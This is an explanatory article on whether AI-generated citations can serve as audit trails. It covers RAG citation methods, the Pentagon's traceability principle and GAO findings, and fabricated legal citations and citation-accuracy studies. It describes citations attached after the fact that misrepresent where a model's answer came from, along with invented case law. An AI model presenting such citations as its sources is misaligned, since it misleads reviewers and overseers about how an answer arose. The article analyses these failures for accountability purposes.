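# Whether AI citations and source attributions can serve as audit trails

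## What a later reviewer needs, and what a model's citation is

Many AI systems that answer questions in prose also cite sources. A search assistant puts numbered markers after its sentences, a legal research tool lists cases, and some systems also display the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, called its chain of thought. A reader can use this material to check whether an answer is true, but an investigator who arrives after an accident or a bad decision needs to know how the system produced the answer and who relied on it. Organisations that expect such questions keep audit trails, and the US Department of Defense asks for AI whose data sources, methods and design people can audit, a property it calls traceability. Whether citations can serve as an audit trail depends on what an audit trail has to contain and how a model produces its citations.

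### What an audit trail is for

An audit trail is a time-ordered record, protected against alteration, from which a later reviewer can reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. The term is used in both accounting and computing. ATIS's *audit trail*, a glossary entry from a telecommunications standards body, covers both the records that accounting operations leave as a basis for audit and the events through which someone can trace the transactions that changed a record. NIST's *audit trail*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes computer-security definitions that emphasise reconstruction. The record has to let a reviewer follow the activities around an event "from inception to result".

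A reviewer needs an audit trail to find where a fault arose, settle who is responsible and fix the right part. NIST's *Audit Trails*, a chapter of the agency's introductory handbook on computer security, says each entry should give the time of the event, the user it belongs to, the program or command that started it, and the result. It adds that if the trail also keeps "before" and "after" copies of a changed record, managers can work out whether a user, the software or some other source introduced an error. The chapter also says analysts can often distinguish an operator's mistake, where the system did as instructed, from a fault in the system itself, such as poorly tested replacement code. If a file is corrupted, staff can use the recorded changes to help rebuild it.

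A record can't serve as an audit trail if the people or programs under review can edit it. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for US government computers that handled classified material, required protection for both the trail and the mechanism that writes it. It also recommended that the administrator who selects which events to log should be unable to exempt their own actions. The guide notes that any selection made beforehand may miss important events, because nobody can predict very well which ones will matter later.

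When a model writes its own citations, the component under review produces the record and chooses what goes into it. The usual alternative is an event log, in which the surrounding software, not the model, records inputs, retrieved text, tool calls and outputs.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, apply the older idea to AI using an imagined bank. A customer follows the advice of the bank's mortgage assistant and later learns from the underwriters that the product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running that day, with which instructions and settings, and who had approved the release and any emergency fixes since. In many deployments, they write, that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. They propose keeping it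 in a tamper-evident ledger. They acknowledge that the ledger could verify the order of events but not show that one caused another, and that the bank would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got this advice.

A citation seems to provide what a later reviewer is missing, because it ties one sentence to one source and most readers will assume the sentence came from that source.

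### Where a model's answer comes from

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers (a trillion of them in some recent models) that training adjusts over enormous quantities of text. What the model knows from training, rather than from text it is given, is called its parametric memory. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training turns knowledge from the data into parameters, which do not by default link back to the data. So when a model states a fact from memory, an engineer cannot look up a stored entry that lists the source.

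In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and gives both to the model, usually with an instruction to answer only from those passages. Even with that instruction, the model can draw on its parametric memory, and the finished sentence doesn't show whether a given figure came from the passages or from that memory. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, notes that a standard RAG system has to be extended before it gives explicit references to the documents it retrieved.

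### Three ways of producing a citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, sort the methods by when the citation enters the process:

- The model writes its answer from memory, and software then searches for sources that fit.
- The model reads retrieved passages and writes an answer without citations. A second search, independent of the first, then finds sources to attach.
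- The model reads retrieved passages and writes the answer and its citations together.

A commercial product illustrates the trouble with the first two. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that takes a finished text and a set of reference passages, and returns a citation for each sentence that the passages fully support. Given a short encyclopedia passage about the film *Titanic*, it attaches a citation to the statement that James Cameron directed the film, but not to the statement that Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet starred in it, because only half of that is true. The text can come from a model or a person, and the request doesn't indicate which, or what the writer had read.

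The citations depend only on the finished answer and the set of reference texts, not on the process that produced the answer. A model that copied a sentence from the reference texts, a model that recalled it from training and a person who typed it from memory would all receive the same citations for the same words. The second search may find a passage that the model did use, but it would have returned the same citation if the model hadn't used it. Wallat and colleagues call such citations "unfaithful to the model by design", which seems right, because better search would improve the match between sentence and source without adding any information about where the sentence came from.

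*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that write citations with the answer and four that add them afterwards, on four datasets. Two annotators from a university library checked samples of the output. They found every claim properly backed in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% where the model had cited as it wrote, and somewhat fewer fabricated or stray citations (37% against 41%). The paper recommends adding citations afterwards as the first choice for high-stakes work. Nearly all the methods ran on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the advice may well be sound for a reader who wants to verify a claim. It does not apply to a reviewer who wants to know how the claim arose, because the comparison scored precision, recall, their average, coverage and speed,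 none of which depends on whether the source played any part in the answer. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the methods that cite afterwards attached sources to claims supplied with the dataset, so those citations could not show how a model had produced the claims.

Surveys do not show how much of current practice uses each method. Of the 126 approaches that Schreieder and colleagues found using outside evidence, 58% retrieve it before the model writes and 18% afterwards. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents. But a system that retrieves first can still run a second search to attach its citations, so the 58% combines the second and third methods.

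The third method at least makes an honest report possible, since the model has the passages in its context when it writes the marker. In Anthropic's version, described in *Citations*, each supplied document is split into sentences. The model writes a pointer in a fixed format, and software converts it into the quoted passage and its location. This should keep out invented references. *Citations* offers developers passages "that support each claim", which describes the fit between passage and claim. It also warns that the system does not guarantee a citation for every value it extracts.

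Cohere's *RAG Citations* goes further and states that in "fast" mode, where the model writes citations inline, they appear "at the exact moment the model uses" a piece of outside text. It calls this "immediate traceability". But a marker's position in the output cannot establish that the model was drawing on the cited passage when it wrote the marker. In the default mode, called "accurate", the model finishes the whole answer before supplying citations. "Accurate" here refers to how well each citation matches a stretch of the answer.

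A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped cause the model to make the statement. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. The model answers Berlin and cites a document that gives Berlin as the capital. The output would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced the answer without using the document and then attached it because it agreed. They call the second case post-rationalization.

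### Six questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who holds an answer with a citation attached has six things to find out:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the statement?
3. Was it before the model when the model wrote the answer?
4. Did it affect the answer?
5. Which system produced the answer, down to the version of the model, its instructions and its settings?
6. Who acted on the answer, and under what unaltered record?

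Anyone who can get the source can answer the first two questions, and together the answers establish correctness. The third is about a past event, so the reviewer needs an event log from the time. A new search is a weak substitute because the collection may have changed since. The fourth is about cause, and even a complete log can't answer it, because a passage can be in a model's input without affecting the answer. A source can also influence an answer through the training text alone, which is one reason to keep the third and fourth questions separate. The last two are about the organisation around the model, and none of the citation formats described above has a place to record the answers.

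### An invented case: the bridge

In a hypothetical case, a county roads department runs a RAG system over its own files. A planner asks what load a certain bridge can carry. The system answers 60 tonnes and cites a 2019 survey. The collection also holds a newer survey, in which inspectors found corrosion and cut the limit to 40 tonnes. The planner approves a 55-tonne lorry, and the deck gives way.

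Suppose the fault was in the document. A clerk had marked the 2019 survey "rating in force" when it should have been marked as superseded. The search returned both surveys, and the model followed the one that appeared valid. A new model or search engine would have given the same answer, so the repair is to correct the marking and check the other files that passed through the same office.

Or suppose the search missed the newer survey because it had arrived as a scanned image without machine-readable text. The model received only the 2019 survey, and its output accurately reflected that. The department would then have to make its scans searchable, starting with the other surveys that arrived the same way.

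In a third version, the documents were in order and the search returned both. The model's training text contained years of press reports with the old figure, and it wrote 60 from parametric memory. It then cited the one retrieved document that contained 60. Changing the files or the search would not prevent this error. The department needs a different model, or a software check that compares any load limit with the latest survey before the answer goes out. It should also test the system on other bridges whose limits have changed.

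In all three versions, the planner sees the same sentence with the same marker citing the same 2019 survey. The citation is correct each time, because the survey exists and gives 60 tonnes. Any process that looks for support for "60 tonnes" will skip a survey that gives 40, so the citation could hardly have been to anything else. The screen shows the statement and its citation, but not the passages the search returned or where the figure came from.

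A department that has only the screen to go on will probably blame the cited 2019 survey and delete it. If the survey was wrongly marked, deleting it corrects the answer for this bridge but leaves every other mismarked file in place. If the search was at fault, the system now has no survey of the bridge that it can find. If the model was writing from memory, it may well keep answering 60, with another citation or none.

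An event log would quickly narrow down the cause. If the newer survey is missing from the passages the model received, the search is at fault. If both surveys are there and one is marked incorrectly, the reviewer has reason to suspect the document, but the log cannot prove that the marking affected the answer. Testing that requires an experiment. Wallat and colleagues point out that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer, or at least how the model arrives at it. The reviewer can change the figure in a copy of the 2019 survey from 60 to 58 and ask the question again. An answer of 58 would suggest that the model used the document, while 60 would suggest that it relied on memory. The test needs the same model, instructions and settings that were in use on the day, so the reviewer must be able to answer the fifth question before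 trying the fourth. The result also determines whether the records office, the team that runs the search or whoever approved the model is responsible for the wrong figure. The sixth question covers the planner's decision to approve the lorry on the basis of one cited line, and the department can answer it only if it kept a record of the approval.

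## The Pentagon's traceability principle, 2019 to 2026

The citation in the bridge case contained no information about the system that produced it. The US Department of Defense has had a policy on such information since February 2020, when it adopted traceability as one of five ethical principles for AI. The principle is a single sentence about how people build, document and understand a system, and it does not mention what the system writes.

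### From technical experts to relevant personnel

The sentence began as advice from the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee that doesn't speak for the department. The Board's *AI Principles*, a short report from October 2019, recommended that the department's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Board's wording of "traceable", which it explained at length in a supporting document, describes the state of a profession. The Board wrote that the department's "AI engineering discipline should be sufficiently advanced" for technical experts to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how people develop it and how it operates. That understanding was to include "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

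The Board wrote about a discipline because it saw AI as a young one. It pointed out that people built bridges and buildings before civil engineering was a formal field, and that many accidents followed. Civil and chemical engineers then developed an ethical culture by holding one another to obligations of technical excellence. On that view, a team that can't explain where its training data came from is doing its job badly, like a bridge builder who hasn't calculated the loads.

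The Department of Defense changed the wording when it adopted the principle. Its February 2020 news report, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, applies the sentence to AI "capabilities", which the department will develop and deploy so that "relevant personnel" have the appropriate understanding. The department could have complied with the Board's version by training good engineers, even if one of its products was poorly documented, but the adopted version requires somebody to understand each system that goes into use.

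"Relevant personnel" is also a wider group than technical experts. It could include commanders who rely on a system, officials who buy it or accident investigators. But the department decides who is relevant, and the sentence doesn't mention reviewers. If a staff officer used a system that only the program office understood, the office could still argue that it had complied.

The adopted text also adds the word "with", saying that people should have this understanding "including with transparent and auditable methodologies". Read strictly, this wording makes the methods and documents a means of understanding the system. A memo from the Department of Defense (2021) restated the principle in May 2021 without the added word, so probably nobody considered it very important.

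All three versions call for an "appropriate" understanding but don't define the word. One argument for leaving it undefined is that no single standard fits every system. The Board's supporting document quotes US diplomats who made this argument about human judgment in 2016, when they defended the same word in talks on autonomous weapons. A tool that schedules truck maintenance presumably needs less study than one that helps select targets. But a later reviewer can't hold anyone to an "appropriate" understanding unless somebody wrote down beforehand how much understanding the particular system required.

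### What the Board wanted before and after deployment

In the supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board divided traceability into development and deployment. During development, the design methodology, design documents and data sources should go to the right part of the department. The Board wanted more than a list of where data came from, and pointed to datasheets, a format that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed. In a datasheet, the creator of a dataset records why they collected it, what it contains, which population they sampled and when, how they cleaned and labelled it, what uses they foresee and when people should stop using it. Model cards provide similar documentation for trained models.

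In the third version of the bridge case, the model took its figure of 60 tonnes from old press reports in its training text. A reviewer could have learned from a datasheet that the model was trained on news archives up to a certain year, which would have made memory a plausible source of the figure. The datasheet could not have shown that the figure came from those reports.

For systems already in use, the Board made several suggestions, most of them hedged with "may". It accepted that nobody could trace all the incoming data that some systems keep learning from. It proposed automatic probes that would test a system on hypothetical cases to check for bias, brittleness or a mismatch between the training data and the world. It thought the results could give "a sufficient history of system operation". They would be good evidence of how a system tends to behave, and a county that regularly probed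 its bridge system with superseded surveys might well have found the fault before the lorry incident. But an investigation usually starts from a real case, and probes record only how the system answered hypothetical ones.

The Board also suggested after-action reviews of what a system did on a deployment. These reviews need stored data, but a small device in the field has limited weight and power to spare for storage, so the Board called for research into the trade-off.

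The Board's remaining suggestion was to log who has access to a system and under what authority, and in some cases who used it and for what purpose. It was concerned about misuse, especially "off-label" use, where people apply a system to a job its makers never tested. These logs come closest to the kind of audit trail NIST describes, but the Board did not discuss protecting them from alteration when it explained traceability. The adopted sentence doesn't mention logs, whereas the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to build in logging. A program office could therefore claim traceability based on good design documents while keeping no record of any particular use.

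The Board discussed "explainable AI", meaning systems that can give the logic behind a recommendation, under reliability rather than traceability. It proposed that the amount of explanation should depend on the mission, with little or none needed where no life, well-being or property is at stake. A citation or a written chain of thought is much closer to explainable AI than to anything in the Board's pages on traceability.

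NATO combined explainability and traceability in one of the six principles for military AI that its defence ministers adopted in October 2021. The principle commits members to AI applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methodologies, sources and procedures, and through verification and validation by NATO or individual countries. The American wording is more specific about what an auditor should find, listing data sources, design procedure and documentation, while NATO's is more definite that someone will carry out an assessment. A supplier might offer a model's own explanation of its answer as evidence that the system is "understandable", but even a fluent explanation cannot replace validation, which requires testing the system.

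### What would satisfy each part

The Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2022), a set of slides from a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reduces the principle to transparent methodologies, data transparency, auditability and clear documentation. The slides tell staff to challenge anyone who calls a system "unknowable" or "opaque", and to ask what metrics its makers use and who is ultimately responsible. They also warn that more transparency can add complexity.

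The principle does not specify which documents would satisfy it, so the table gives one interpretation. It uses the Board's suggestions where the Board made them and extends them to a system that retrieves documents.

| Part of the principle | A record that would satisfy it | What a reviewer still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | A datasheet for each training set, and a dated inventory of the documents the system can search | Which passages the search returned for one question |
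| Methods | A model card, test plans, the chosen metrics and the results of probes | Why the model gave one particular answer |
| Design procedure | Design documents and a dated list of changes to the model, its instructions and its settings | Whether a given change caused a given error |
| Documentation | Completed project worksheets, with earlier versions kept | Whether anyone acted on the problems they list |
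| Understanding by personnel | Training records and, better, the results of an exercise in which staff diagnose a planted fault | Whether the person on duty that day understood the system |

The data row will be the hardest to fill for a commercial language model. The department can inventory its own documents, but the vendor holds the training data and may treat its composition as a trade secret. "Data sources" is also ambiguous for such systems. The Board's 2019 advice concerned machine learning datasets, so it fits training data best. Documents that a search engine supplies to the model when a user asks a question are also data sources in the ordinary sense. An auditor would want to know about them, but the Board did not discuss them.

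### From memo to worksheet

The May 2021 memo turned the five principles into a programme called Responsible AI. The Department of Defense set out six "foundational tenets" for it: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem and the AI workforce. The tenets concern how the department organises itself, and traceability is not among them. The memo also created a working council and gave it 150 days to produce a final implementation plan, so the deadline would have fallen in October 2021.

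The department issued the plan, known as the Pathway, in 2022, with 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry out most of the plan. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the five principles were not enough to guide work from development through acquisition to operations. It described agreement on terms and definitions as a basic task still to be done. That seems right for "traceable", which might mean version control to an engineer and footnotes to an intelligence analyst.

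The best account of applying the principles to real projects comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Its guidelines, first published in November 2021, are worksheets that vendors and officials fill in during planning, development and deployment. The unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes 11 vendors' experiences using them.

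Some vendors worried about trade secrets. One was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because the answer might reveal something about its algorithm. The Unit promised confidentiality and told the vendor that source code was neither necessary nor sufficient. It asked for a description of the metrics the vendor used in training and deployment, which resolved the vendor's concern. This is an encouraging sign that secrecy and auditability can coexist, although a vendor's description of its metrics is much weaker evidence than running the tests.

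Other first answers were too short to judge. The Unit roughly estimated that proper answers would take two to six hours per worksheet at each stage, and longer for risky projects. It also told vendors that finishing the process meant they had identified and documented problems, not necessarily solved them. A later investigator can use a worksheet from the planning stage to prove that a team knew about a weakness two years before it caused an accident.

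The problems were worse after deployment. In many cases the department lacked the people or tools to monitor vendors' systems and depended on the vendors to monitor themselves. Customers rarely budgeted for monitoring. Vendors were slow to share how they ran their models in operation and often put off building tools to explain them. The Defense Innovation Unit recommended training staff to audit AI and added that, to its knowledge, nobody in the defence enterprise had yet audited a deployed system. The department had committed to auditable methods almost three years earlier.

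### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave "Responsible AI" a different meaning in his strategy memo for the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (2026). In a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and models whose makers' usage policies might limit lawful military applications. He ordered benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days and "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts within 180 days. The CDAO must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

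The memo doesn't name or repeal the five principles, and it doesn't use the word "traceable". The traceability principle therefore formally remains policy. Its status in practice depends on how the CDAO aligns the older guidance.

Other parts of the memo affect traceability more directly than the redefinition does. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A system used to draft a document in March may have gone through several models by October, so anyone reviewing the document then will need a record of which one wrote it. Keeping that record is easy, but reassessing each model within a month is hard for an office that was already struggling to monitor older ones. The memo also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The traceability principle rests on a memorandum from an earlier secretary, so the board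 could apparently waive documentation rules that have no other basis.

Some of Hegseth's orders are aimed at speed and competition but might also help an auditor. Military departments must keep catalogues of their data assets up to date. Program managers must obtain documentation good enough for an outside firm to connect its own components without the original contractor's help. The CDAO must measure how much people use AI systems. However, the catalogues, interface documents and usage figures don't record how an AI system produced a particular answer.

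### What GAO found in ten cases

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on how Responsible AI was working. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO asked 10 parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one use each.

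Four respondents told GAO that no requirements for their chosen system matched the Responsible AI tenets, although one tenet says the department will write responsible AI into all applicable requirements. Seven respondents expected someone to continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not. Governance looked better, as nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

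GAO warned that 10 cases can't show how common any of this is across the department. They are under 3% of the reported total, and each component answered about only one system. A respondent who doesn't know about monitoring may work on a system that someone else monitors. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so its answers describe the programme before Hegseth's memo.

The survey tested the tenets, not traceability on its own, so its results don't show that four systems lacked datasheets or that three had no logs. The Air Force gave the answer most relevant to traceability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), it replied that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, which the principle says relevant personnel should understand. The Defense Innovation Unit had met the same reluctance in 2022. The Marine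 Corps' difficulty was that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment.

GAO also found that the working council, which was meant to help fix such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that covers most or all of the survey period. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The council had met since, but it still had no charter, and GAO thought it might stop meeting again. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office in charge had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were unfinished. The department agreed with both of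 GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing.

### Footnotes in intelligence reports

Defence organisations have rules for citing sources in individual documents that predate the AI principles. Intelligence Community Directive 206, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets sourcing requirements for the analytic reports that US intelligence agencies distribute, including agencies inside the Pentagon. Analysts must cite their sources, normally in endnotes, and the directive provides for short descriptions of the sources' quality and credibility. A companion standard, ICS 206-01, covers citing public, commercial and open-source material.

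A reader of such a report can check whether the cited cable or article supports the judgment. The endnote doesn't prove that the analyst reached the judgment by reading that source, since people also form a view first and look for support later. But a named analyst can answer questions, an agency may still have the drafts, and a supervisor can ask why one source outweighed another. The 2015 directive, written before today's chatbots, relies on this arrangement without needing to state it. If a model writes the endnotes, they may look the same while the named analyst knows much less about how the sources were chosen.

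### Drafting reports to Congress with GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, one of the seven lead projects in the January strategy, is meant to give commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff at every level of classification. Staff already use AI to write reports that Congress requires by law. The number of required reports grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said AI had cut the time they take "exponentially".

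ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* repeats a story that Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told at a conference in April. A short-staffed team had to write a congressional report, and Glassman told them to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". A week later they returned with what they called "the best report we've written in the past five years". That may be a fair judgment of the text, but even an excellent report can contain paragraphs whose origin nobody can identify.

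Suppose a staff officer loads a dozen test reports into a system like this and asks it for a draft about a new radar. The draft states that the radar passed its cold-weather trials and cites one of the reports. Congress funds the next batch of radars, and the radar fails in Alaska.

An investigator can find out whether the cited paper exists and supports the statement by opening it. That may often be enough for Congress, whose members mostly want to know whether the report is true. The officer's list of uploads shows which papers were available, but not which passages reached the model. Establishing that still requires an event log, which neither the citation nor the wording of the principle guarantees.

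The traceability principle helps more with the fifth question, about the system. If the department has followed it, the investigator can get the design documents and test results, and find someone who understands how the tool handles uploaded files. To connect these to the draft, they also need to know which model was running that day. On the sixth question, the signature at the end of the report identifies the official who approved it but doesn't show whether anyone compared the draft with the trial report. The access and purpose logs that the Board suggested in 2019 would at least identify who used the tool and for what.

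That leaves the fourth question, whether the trial report affected the sentence. The investigator could test this as in the bridge case, by altering a copy of the report and asking again, but only with the model, instructions and settings that produced the draft. The principle doesn't require anyone to keep them, and the department aims to install new models within 30 days of their release, so it may soon stop running the old one.

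## Citations in court filings and AI search answers: do the sources exist and support the claim?

Outsiders can check most AI citations by opening the source, and judges and researchers have done so on a large scale. They have found citations to sources that don't exist, citations to real sources that don't support the statement, and factual statements with no citation. A quick lookup is enough to catch most invented sources, but someone has to read a real source to find out that it doesn't support the claim. An uncited claim gives the reader no source to check.

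### Invented cases, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 two lawyers suing the airline Avianca over a client's injury used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief citing court decisions that it had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents, lists at least six invented decisions in the case. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Anyone who investigates an AI answer by asking the model to back it up may likewise receive invented evidence.

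Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that it held about 712 decisions by the end of that year, about 90% of which courts had written in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

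The quarterly figures have fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. The fall is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks. The last quarter still had five weeks left, and a database that depends on referrals and searches tends to add entries late.

These numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a mistake, either. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

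### Fletcher v. Experian

The errors have also become harder to spot. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, an order of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, Elrod (2026) observed that they are now often "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases".

The order arose from an appeal over penalties against a lawyer who had sued a lender and a credit bureau. Heather Hersh, from the same firm, filed a reply brief. In December 2025 the judges sent her a list of 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. The brief gave a precise reference to a real decision for nearly all the quotations. It attributed four of the quotations to *Fox v. Vice*, a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, and one to the lender's own brief. It also cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a penalty, when the court in that case had upheld one.

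Hersh replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges didn't believe her and asked which versions. She named Google Scholar and three other free databases, along with two generative AI products. The judges read the free databases' summaries of the cases in her brief and found none of the false quotations. When they asked directly about AI, Hersh admitted using it, but said she had done so only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges rejected that too, and concluded that she had used AI to draft a substantial part of the brief, if not all of it, and hadn't checked the result. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

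Because the decisions were public, the judges could compare each quotation with its supposed source. They could establish much less about the other review questions, and the order doesn't identify the product that generated the quotations, its version or the instructions Hersh gave it. The record was enough for a court, because a lawyer is responsible for a brief however she wrote it, but an engineer trying to repair the tool would have learned almost nothing from it.

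### Why courts catch invented cases

Court decisions have standard references that anyone can look up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that checks references against more than 18 million citations and flags those it can't find. But a reference can exist and belong to another case, as happened with one of the invented cases in *Mata*.

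Looking up a citation can't show whether a real case supports the point. For that error, Hicks advises reading the cited case carefully. A real case may also support the point but no longer be good law because a higher court has overturned it, much as the 2019 bridge survey gave a load limit that inspectors later lowered. Lawyers catch this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision.

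Someone also has to be motivated to check the citations. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes an English case in which a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case, *R v J*, three times in her written reasons for continuing to prosecute a boy. A more senior prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The written reasons stayed in the files for more than five months until the Crown Prosecution Service disclosed them to the boy's lawyers, who found the false citation in about a week.

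The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but decided that the error made no difference to the outcome, as *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) also reported. Their judgment doesn't mention AI. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI summary in an internet search. The prosecution service attributed the error to internet research but didn't confirm that an AI summary was the source.

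A court can miss an invented citation that nobody has challenged. *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, published by Legal Futures, describes an earlier case in which prosecutors cited two invented authorities and a junior barrister repeated them in a second document. The citations were in the court's papers when a judge considered whether the case could proceed, but nobody identified them as invented. The junior barrister eventually queried them internally, shortly before the other side did.

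Finally, a named person signs a brief. The Fifth Circuit could question Hersh because hers was the only signature, and in the English case the prosecutor had to explain herself in a witness statement. The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked its output, but it dropped the idea because existing rules already made lawyers responsible for accuracy. Holding lawyers responsible works whatever software they used, but only if the court can check the filing against public records.

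A model's answers still need checking even when it is connected to a real legal database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialist legal research tools that used retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Links that work and links that never existed

A person reading an AI answer on the web has fewer safeguards than a person reading a court filing. Nobody signs the answer, no opposing lawyer checks its sources, and the web has no official index. But researchers have been checking the sources in these answers.

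*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. Software then checked whether each link worked, and another model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts. The table gives the share of each model's citations that passed each test, for five of the models.

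| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For most of these models, nearly all citations link to a working page, usually on the right subject, but the page often doesn't support the claim. The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, shows only whether the cited page supports the claim, so a claim that fails may still be true.

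More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts from different pages as the number of pages grows, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test this directly. They built their own research agent around each model, so the AI companies' research products may do better or worse.

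A dead link may once have led to a real page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked each dead link against the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It counted a link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if there was none. Across 10 models and agents from 2024 and 2025, 5% to 18% of all links were dead, and 3% to 13% of all links were counted as hallucinated.

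Deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for models that ran a single search. But the study included only two such agents, Google's at 13.3% and OpenAI's at 3.5%. Most of OpenAI's dead links pointed to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, which seems doubtful because the method also counts a real page as hallucinated if it has disappeared and the archive never saved it.

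Developers can largely fix dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own citations before answering. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three models, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A link tester can't detect when a working link leads to a page that doesn't support the claim.

Even a working link to a supporting page may be weak evidence, because the page itself may be AI-generated. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get AI systems to cite them, reports an audit of 19,154 cited pages in which a detector labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but the figure suggests that AI answers sometimes cite text written by other models.

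### Two measurements of Google's AI Overviews

More than 2 billion people see AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Two studies from 2026 give very different figures for how well the cited sources support the claims in these summaries.

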